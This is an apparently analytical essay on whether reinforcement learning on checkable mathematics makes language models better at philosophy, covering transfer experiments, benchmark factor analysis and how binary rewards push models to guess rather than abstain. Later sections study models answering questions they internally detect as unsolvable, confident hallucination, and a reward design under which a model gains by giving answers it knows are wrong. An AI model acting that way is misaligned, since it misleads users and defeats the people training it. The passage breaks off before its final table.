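In 2023 Dai was discussing with the researcher Carl Shulman whether the same AI methods would work for science and philosophy. A commenter pointed out that Dai was good at philosophy as well as programming and cryptography, and suggested that intelligence and careful thinking were the common factor. Dai replied that cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful to survive in their field, but most are not particularly good philosophers. He thought at least one more ingredient was probably necessary, which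 he called good philosophical intuitions, such as the intuition that philosophy matters enough to think about. He had little idea how to break this ingredient down further.

This is one person's impression, and it relies on Dai's own view of what good philosophy is. Many cryptographers have also never tried to become good at philosophy, so an excellent cryptographer may be bad at ethics because she has spent no time on it.

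Statistics also gives a reason to expect what Dai describes, even if intelligence matters a great deal. Suppose that intelligence and philosophical ability have a correlation of 0.6 across the whole population, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cryptographers are all near the top of the range in intelligence, so they differ in it much less than people in general do. If both traits follow a bell curve, the correlation would fall to about 0.23 among the most intelligent 1% of people. Most of the variation in philosophical ability among them would come from other things, such as interest, practice and perhaps intuition.

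So Dai's observation is compatible with a common ability that matters a lot across the whole range of human talent. But the leading AI models are also bunched near the top in mathematics, so small differences in their scores would be a poor guide to which is the better philosopher, even if the two abilities were fairly closely related.

### What human training and disagreement can tell us

Chess masters are more intelligent than average, which led some people to hope that chess lessons would make children more intelligent. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. Overall, children who received the training did somewhat better on tests of other skills, but the benefit was smaller in better-designed studies. It tended to be smaller when the comparison group was given some other new activity,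 which suggests that part of the apparent benefit came from the novelty of taking part.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. These contained 233 estimates of *far transfer*, the effect of training on tasks unlike those people practised. After the researchers adjusted for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average far-transfer effect was zero. Memory training did improve performance on similar memory tasks.

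Intelligence can therefore help with both chess and mathematics even though practising chess doesn't improve a person's mathematics. The same could be true of mathematics and philosophy. But these studies are a poor guide to machines, because a child who takes chess lessons for a year changes only a little, whereas developers can adjust every part of a model over millions of attempts at problems. The studies also didn't measure philosophical ability. They do show that we can't assume practising one skill will improve a very different one just because the two tend to go together.

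Professional philosophers are a more direct test, since they're trained in the kind of careful thinking the commenter had in mind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to other academics and non-academics. In two of the scenarios, someone could save five people from a runaway trolley, by diverting it towards one person in one case and by pushing one person into its path in the other. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios, which has no bearing on whether diverting the trolley is right. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

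In their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so the expected number saved is also 200. When Tversky and Kahneman devised the puzzle in 1981, 72% of people chose the certain option when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die, although the outcomes were identical. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to such wording than other academics. Making them pause to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issue.

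These experiments favour Dai's side. Philosophers are good at following arguments, but this doesn't seem to make their intuitions about cases more stable. A language model trained on human writing might have the same weakness, though the weakness would be much easier to correct in a model. A developer could show the scenarios to fresh copies of the model in every order and train it to give the same verdict each time, whether or not that verdict was right.

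Philosophers also disagree when nobody manipulates the order. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked 1,785 philosophers for their views on 100 questions. On Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. If one of those answers is correct, at most about 56% of the philosophers who took a side were right (39 ÷ 70). Respondents were split even more evenly over the main moral theories, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

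If intelligence and careful thinking were enough to answer these questions, we would expect trained philosophers to agree more than this. However, the survey's organisers chose questions that divide the profession, and agreement was much higher on some of them. About 80% accepted that there is an external world we can know about, for example. A model much more capable than any human might also find something that settles Newcomb's problem, just as biologists eventually found decisive evidence for evolution. But the survey does suggest that a model with the intelligence and care of a good philosopher would still get many open questions wrong, and that the philosophical writing models learn from contains capable defences of every side.

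### The general factor in benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general factor explained much of the pattern. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in AI models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a strong general factor among newer models as well. He also found a smaller pattern in which some models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better than their overall level would suggest at tasks that require acting over many steps, and worse at vision and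 mathematics.

The general factor is real evidence against the idea that every skill is separate. A model that does well in mathematics will usually do well in programming and science too. But every test behind these results has an answer key, and the mathematics of factor analysis shows why that matters. In the simplest version, a model's score on test *j* is

score on test *j* = λⱼ × *g* + the part specific to that test

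where *g* is the model's general ability and λⱼ, the test's *loading*, measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9 would have correlations of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with one another, and a researcher could work back from those correlations to the loadings.

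Philosophical ability would also have a loading on general ability, but researchers can't calculate it from tests of other abilities. If it were 0.9, general ability would explain 0.9² = 81% of the differences between models in philosophy. If it were 0.3, it would explain only 9%. Benchmark scores in mathematics and code would be the same in either case, however many tests researchers added.

Even a high loading wouldn't mean that a model was good at philosophy, because a correlation only shows how models compare with one another. If accuracy in philosophy ranged from 5% to 20% across models, and the models best at mathematics were always the ones at 20%, the correlation could be perfect. Those models would be preferable to the others, but still too inaccurate to trust.

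The factor may also not be an ability at all. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern, as long as each test drew on a large and overlapping sample of them. For AI models, an even simpler explanation is that companies with more money and computing power train larger models on more data, then work to improve them on every popular benchmark at once. This would make scores in law, chemistry and algebra rise together even if the skills had little in common. Performance in philosophy might improve too, particularly where it depends on knowledge and clear writing, but nobody can tell how much from tests in which every question has an agreed answer.

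### Being able to do it and being disposed to

A model might have the ability and still not use it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, distinguishes two things an AI would need: the *capability* to be good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and the *disposition* to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, so he worries more about disposition.

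Carlsmith sees much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose a highly capable AI wants to avoid manipulating someone. It can predict that she will agree to a proposal if it is described one way and refuse if it is described another way. Asking her which description she prefers doesn't help, because her answer will also depend on how the AI phrases the question. The AI has to decide for itself what counts as manipulation in a situation no human has faced. It may know exactly what people would say after careful reflection and still apply some other standard.

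In mathematics, the gap between a model's ability and its inclination to use it is less of a problem, because training with automatic checks tends to develop both together. No equivalent check rewards a model for extending the concept of manipulation as people would want. Its proofs may show that it can reason carefully, but not how it will use that ability when no check is available.

Carlsmith bases his confidence about AI's capability on the argument that an AI better than humans at everything would be better at human-like philosophy. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that an AI better than humans at mathematics and science would also be better at philosophy. That second claim is more plausible if human-like philosophy means predicting what people would endorse, which is a different task from finding out whether they would be right. A model can learn a great deal from human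 writing about what people would endorse.

Carlsmith thinks there may sometimes be no objectively correct answer to a philosophical question. In his example, people deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable might extend their existing moral practices in several ways, none more correct than the others. They might still care a great deal that an AI follows their own way of extending those practices, even if they can't say exactly what it is. Teaching an AI ethics would then be more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics. People from different cultures, or even the same one, might want different things from the AI.

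But he thinks much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear reasoning in general, together with logic, respect for evidence and habits such as preferring simple theories, which have worked well in subjects with more objective answers. He therefore recommends training on related skills, including mathematics, legal analysis and the calibration that good forecasting requires. A general ability could improve all of that. But a model could not use it to work out which of several equally coherent ways of thinking about pigs belongs to the people it is meant to help, and two models with identical mathematical records might choose differently.

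## What training on checkable answers does to performance elsewhere

To study how much philosophical ability depends on a general ability, which benchmark scores can't show, researchers can train a model on one subject and measure how its performance changes in others. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a model's answers to open philosophical questions, it must do so through transfer, because those questions have no agreed answers to train on.

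In early 2025 people disagreed about how much transfer to expect. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why reasoning models will generalize* that models trained to write long chains of thought would improve at many tasks outside mathematics and code, including some that are hard to verify. Helen Toner considered it an open question whether progress would spread to subjects that software can't grade. Several groups have since run relevant experiments, mostly with small models.

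### One step of training

RLVR adjusts a model to make this average as high as possible:

average of r(x, y), where r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) matches a(x), and 0 otherwise

Here x is a problem, y is a response the model writes, ans(y) is the final answer in that response, and a(x) is the reference answer. Training with a reward model replaces the check with a score for the whole response, s(x, y):

average of s(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

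In this formula, π is the model being trained and π₀ is a fixed copy of it from before training. KL measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, a model may learn to write strange text that happens to score well. Only the first formula needs a reference answer, so a developer who wanted to train a model directly on Newcomb's problem would have to use the second.

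Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes 16 responses, of which 4 end in the correct answer, 5,050. The average reward is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a method that subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.43. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6. The update makes every token in the correct responses somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely, with a limit on how far one update can push any token. A typical run repeats this process a few hundred times, with several hundred new problems at each step.

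If all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

Training with a reward model works in the same way, but uses that model's scores instead of 1s and 0s.

### Which subjects gain

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

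Because the public models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that rely more on knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at questions about medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. Solutions in mathematics and code follow definite logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document.

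Philosophy requires both checking whether an argument is valid and deciding whether to accept its premises. If Hu and colleagues are right, training on mathematics should help a model more with the first task than the second, for example when it assesses the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-based questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the skills needed for structured reasoning, but this doesn't explain why the copy did worse in the subjects it was trained on. A second base model, trained on mathematics in the same way, gained a small but statistically significant 1.4 points outside mathematics. Some of the tests may also have measured the wrong thing. One base model scored 3.3% on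 medical questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model probably wasn't giving its answers in the format the grading program expected.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, put more weight on how familiar the model already is with a subject. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (mostly predicting what a program will do without running it). They then trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance in logic, tables and simulation improved little unless the model trained on them directly. In mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores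 much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

The same team's comparison with other groups' models shows that the results of mathematical training can be narrow. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 90% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 0.5% on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. A model of the same size trained on all six GURU subjects, including zebra puzzles, scored 45% on them.

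Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *When Domains Interact*, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. In the logic problems, the solver has to work out from the characters' statements which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

| Training subject | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
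|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised the score on the puzzles only from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%. The puzzles require only deduction, the skill that seemed most likely to carry over from mathematics to philosophy. A small model can evidently get much better at deduction in one format and remain poor at it in another.

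Some of the gains in the table probably don't reflect better reasoning. The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at around 10%, and after training on mathematics it reached only 20%. A model that scores below chance must often be failing to give an answer the grading program accepts, and learning to give one would raise its score in every subject.

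The order of training also mattered. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science alone scored 38% in science, but its score fell to 25% when they then trained it on mathematics. When mathematics came first, its science score was 41%. So a model may lose an ability it gained in one subject when it is later trained on another.

### Two attempts at the same experiment

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. The model improved at code, science and planning, and got no worse at following instructions. Another copy learned by imitating full solutions that a larger model had written. It did almost as well in mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell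 from 69% to 42%. In an audit of more than 20 public models, gains in mathematics also spread further when the models had learned through rewards than by imitation.

A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a different team (Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on essentially the same problems. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions. The table gives scores before and after training on mathematics.

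| Test | Qwen, 2025 experiment | Qwen, 2026 experiment | Gemma, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
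| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Planning scores rose by 55 points in the 2025 experiment and by 12 in the 2026 experiment, but the final scores were nearly the same. The same untrained model started at 11% in the first experiment and 54% in the second, probably because the two teams tested it under different conditions. Qwen got slightly better at following instructions and spotting invented answers in the first experiment, but worse at both in the second. The gains in programming and science are better evidence of transfer, since both teams found them from almost identical starting scores.

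Gemma improved much less in mathematics than Qwen and got slightly worse in science and planning. We therefore can't infer from one base model what training on mathematics does to language models in general.

### Separating the questions from the reward

Comparisons between training on mathematics and training on chat usually change both the questions and the kind of reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Yang and colleagues used, with the same procedure and 5,000 prompts each.

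The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), and chat requests with no reference answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward was either a check against the reference answer or a score from a reward model, which had no access to the reference answers.

Yin and colleagues measured open-ended performance with AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. A language model judges each response against one written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for the length of its responses.

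| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The mathematics scores after training are all within about two points of one another. The model trained on chat did as well as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of its prompts involved mathematics or statistics. The model trained on mathematics with an answer check did better only on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. The model trained on mathematics also improved from 59% to 83% on a programming test, although almost none of its training prompts involved programming.

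The win rates differ far more. On mathematics prompts, replacing the answer check with the reward model added only 4 points, perhaps because a reward model gives similar scores to two correct solutions to an algebra problem. On web questions, the same change added 13 points. Switching from mathematics prompts to chat prompts, with the reward model used for both, added 27 points. More checkable data didn't close the gap. Another team trained a model from the same base with an answer check on 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts, and its win rate was 30.3%.

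The table has no result for training on chat requests with an answer check, because chat requests have no reference answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the final model's 61.2% depended on having a reward model or only on having chat prompts. Open philosophical questions also lack reference answers, so nobody can train on them with an answer check either.

Most of the rise from 4.3% to 29.9% on open-ended tasks probably came from the model learning to answer and then stop, rather than from mathematical skill carrying over. The base model had only learned to continue text, and on another set of open-ended requests about a quarter of its responses ran on until they hit the length limit. After RLVR on mathematics, only 3% did. A model that stops once it has answered will win more comparisons even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

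Yin and colleagues also applied the procedure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. RLVR on mathematics raised its win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 35.1%. The systems people now consult about philosophy can also already follow instructions, so this smaller gain is the better guide to how further training on mathematics would affect their open-ended answers, though it comes from only one small model.

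The gain on MATH500 does seem to come from better reasoning. The base model made reasoning errors on 26.6% of the problems and formatting errors on 1.8%. After RLVR on mathematics, these rates fell to 19.6% and 0.6%. Yang and colleagues reported much larger gains on MATH500, of up to 26 points, but they measured the base model at about 40% before training, and the same model scored 71.6% here. The difference suggests that a good part of their gain came from formatting.

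The win rates depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced the original judge with a newer Google model, the math-trained model's win rate fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the chat model's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. Both judges preferred the chat model by a wide margin, so that result is fairly robust. But a judge's preference for a response isn't evidence that the response is true. Two models could give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem and both beat GPT-4 Turbo most of the time, as long as they explained their answers well.

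A reward model can improve performance in mathematics without reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because strong reward models have learned something about correctness from preferences. That is plausible in mathematics, since whoever ranks the responses can often spot a mistake. A reward model could also learn to give lower scores to philosophical arguments that contain invalid inferences. But it couldn't learn the right answer to Newcomb's problem this way if the people ranking the responses were as divided as philosophers are.

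### Why transfer happens

Many researchers think this kind of training mostly draws out skills that the base model acquired when it learned to predict text. This would explain why mathematics improves after training on almost anything, since the text base models learn from contains a great deal of it. Zhoujun Cheng's team cite earlier work in which random or even incorrect rewards improved some models' mathematics. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the skill. Ziheng Cheng's team found that Qwen without this training solved 16% of the AIME 2024 problems on a typical attempt, but 90% at least once in 1,024 attempts.

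Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both propose that training on other subjects helps so little with logic and puzzles because these were rare in the base models' training text. Neither team measured what was in that text, so this is still a hypothesis. Training may also add new skills as well as draw out old ones. On BoxNet, a task the base model almost never got right, RLVR on mathematics raised the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

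If familiarity is what matters, philosophy should be more like mathematics than like zebra puzzles, because base models are trained on plenty of philosophical writing. Training on mathematics might then make a model noticeably better at philosophical argument. But philosophical writing includes defenses of both answers to Newcomb's problem, so drawing out the skill would help the model argue for either one without showing which is right.

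Another explanation is that RLVR leaves most of the base model unchanged. It raises or lowers the probability of responses that the model wrote itself, which should disturb little that is unrelated to the training task. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved the model's next-token probabilities on requests to follow instructions. It was 0.019 after training with rewards and 0.283 after one version of training by imitation. This helps explain why a model keeps its other abilities, but not why it gets better at them. It also suggests that a base model's leanings about ethics, good or bad, could survive mathematical training largely intact.

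A third possibility is that training on mathematics teaches general habits, such as checking a step, or noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. None of these six studies tests this directly. The closest evidence is Huan and colleagues' finding that training with rewards on mathematics mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So". A habit can also carry over without being useful. When asked for an email resigning from a job, the model that had learned by imitation was much more likely than the base model to use words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and its general performance was worse.

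Going back over its reasoning helps a model only if it can tell that something has gone wrong. In mathematics, a contradiction or an impossible result often reveals the mistake. But suppose a model argues that sparing a billion people a headache justifies letting one person die, then reconsiders. The argument contains no contradiction. The model can find the conclusion repugnant and reject a premise, or it can accept the conclusion, and it can't learn which to do from practice at finding errors in algebra.

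Ziheng Cheng's team offer a more detailed account, which they use to explain why training helps in some subjects and harms in others. They treat each response as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Training on a problem makes the strategies that work there more common, and the change spreads to other questions according to how similar the model's internal representations of them are. With a single training problem, their result is:

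new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (share on the training problem after training ÷ share before)^c

The symbol ∝ means that the shares must be scaled to add up to 1. The number c measures the similarity between the new question and the training problem. Suppose a model has two strategies, calculating and looking for hidden assumptions. Before training, it uses each half the time on a training problem, and training raises calculating to 80%. On a new question with c = 0.5, it calculates 30% of the time before training. After training, calculating has a weight of 0.3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5)^0.5 ≈ 0.38 and looking for assumptions has a weight of 0.7 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)^0.5 ≈ 0.44, so the model calculates about 46% of the time. This change helps if the new question calls for calculation, but if the question contains a false assumption, the model is more likely to miss it.

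This could explain why the same problems had such different effects on Qwen and Gemma, which presumably began with different habits. But the derivation assumes a much simpler system than a real language model, so it is better evidence that the mechanism could work than that it does. To look for the mechanism in practice, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort responses to 240 questions by strategy. After training, Qwen used a different and narrower mix of strategies. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies might be new, or too rare to turn up in 16 attempts.

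We can tell whether a change of strategy is an improvement only if we know which strategies are valid for the question, and people dispute this for Newcomb's problem. If training on mathematics made a model calculate expected payoffs more often, it might also make the model choose one box more often. One-boxers and two-boxers would disagree about whether this improved the model or damaged it, and the training data would not provide evidence for either view.

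### How the predictions have fared

Lambert was right that gains would spread beyond the subjects used in training. Models trained on mathematics have repeatedly improved at code, and often at science. His claim about tasks that are hard to verify has less support. RLVR on mathematics raised the win rate on open-ended requests, but most of the increase disappeared when the model could already follow instructions. Toner's caution about such tasks looks justified, and the results for logic and puzzles suggest that it also applies to some subjects that software can grade.

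These experiments may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. Nearly all the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and each of Yin and colleagues' main training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Companies train their flagship models for far longer on a much wider mixture of tasks. Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family didn't transfer their gains any better, and the GURU results looked much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters. However, the models in both comparisons were far less capable than systems that can prove new theorems. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on those systems because companies generally don't release their base models.

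None of the six studies tested philosophical reasoning. The knights-and-knaves puzzles require deduction but no judgement about premises. The legal and medical questions require judgement, but each has a reference answer. The open-ended requests have no reference answers, but their scores reflect only what a judge prefers. RLVR on mathematics has raised scores on some of the dozens of other tests, lowered them on some and left the rest unchanged, but no one has measured how it affects a model's answers about Newcomb's problem or population ethics.

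## How the same training can make a model worse at open questions

If someone did measure it, they might find that RLVR makes those answers worse. One reason is the way it treats "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.05, and abstaining has an expected reward of 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

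GRPO, the training method described earlier, trains the model to act on this incentive. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a hard problem, of which 2 are correct, 10 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. After GRPO's adjustment, each correct response has a reward of about 2.6, while each wrong answer or abstention has a reward of about −0.4. The update therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does wrong answers. If no response had been correct, the model would have learned nothing, so no problem trains the model to abstain.

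Charging for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c and the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at one half, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises it to about 99%. In the example with 16 responses, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward to −0.5, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention quickly fell almost to zero under the usual reward but remained at a meaningful level with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

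Penalties for wrong answers are hard to set well, though. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested them on a small model that got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. With a penalty of about 2.9, answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 75% accuracy, so the model should have begun to abstain. But its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it kept answering 94% of the time. With a penalty of about 9.4, it would have needed 90% accuracy. It reached only 77% to 80%, and stopped answering altogether within 80 steps. Ideally it would have answered the problems it was very likely to get right and skipped the others.

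*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can get stuck abstaining. Early in training most attempts fail, so abstaining scores better than trying. Once every response to a problem is an abstention, all the responses get the same reward and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' recommendation that graders penalise errors.

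Nobody can apply a penalty for wrong answers to Newcomb's problem without first deciding which answer is wrong. RLVR could still affect a model's answer if the habit of guessing carries over from mathematics. The model might name one moral theory as correct and present the matter as settled, although philosophers split almost evenly between three. Always abstaining would also be a mistake, because a philosopher who is 65% confident that taking both boxes is right should say so and give her reasons. On other questions, the best response may be that the question is confused, and rewarding final answers gives a model no practice at saying that.

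### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that don't warrant a definite answer. Some lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, while others had no known answer or depended on personal viewpoint. A model could pass by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was wrong with the question. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

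On questions where they should have abstained, two models tuned for reasoning did so 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They were worse at this even in mathematics and science. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it generally got no better at abstaining and on some tests got worse. But both models had learned to reason by imitating text from other reasoning models, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about RLVR.

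More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then got worse after RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a reward for clear-cut answers affects how a model handles uncertain questions, but they didn't test this explanation.

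The results by question type are more encouraging for philosophy, since leading models did fairly well on questions with no known answer, and some were nearly perfect on one set of them. They did much worse on questions with false premises and questions whose answers depend on viewpoint. Open philosophical questions can resemble any of these. A model's training data probably includes many statements that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so the model can easily report that the question is unsettled. It would be harder for the model to detect that an unfamiliar question, such as one about the interests of merged minds, rests on a mistaken assumption nobody has written about.

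Sometimes a model seems to detect the difficulty but answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the chains of thought than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. If models already detect the difficulty, developers may only need to change how they respond to it, which should be easier than training them to detect it.

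Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and found that all four became less willing to say "I don't know". On word problems with missing or contradictory information, one model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by 0 to 7 percentage points.

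That result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because every factual question in the test was unanswerable. A model that said "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were almost entirely mathematical, so they couldn't detect this behavior. The smallest model also barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

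This method also needs someone to label the questions that have no answer. That is easy when a researcher has made an algebra problem unsolvable by deleting a number. In philosophy, people disagree about the labels too. A logical positivist would have rewarded a model for dismissing most of metaphysics as meaningless, and a philosopher who thinks positivism refutes itself would say this made the model worse.

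### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can give its best answer and say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a reward they call RLCR:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The second term is the *Brier score*, which people also use to grade forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 90% earns 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.27. A stated confidence of 60% earns an average of 0.36, the highest possible.

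If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is its chance of being right, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the relative weights of correctness and the Brier score. If the Brier score counted double, the expected reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between zero and one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and state zero confidence.

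Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

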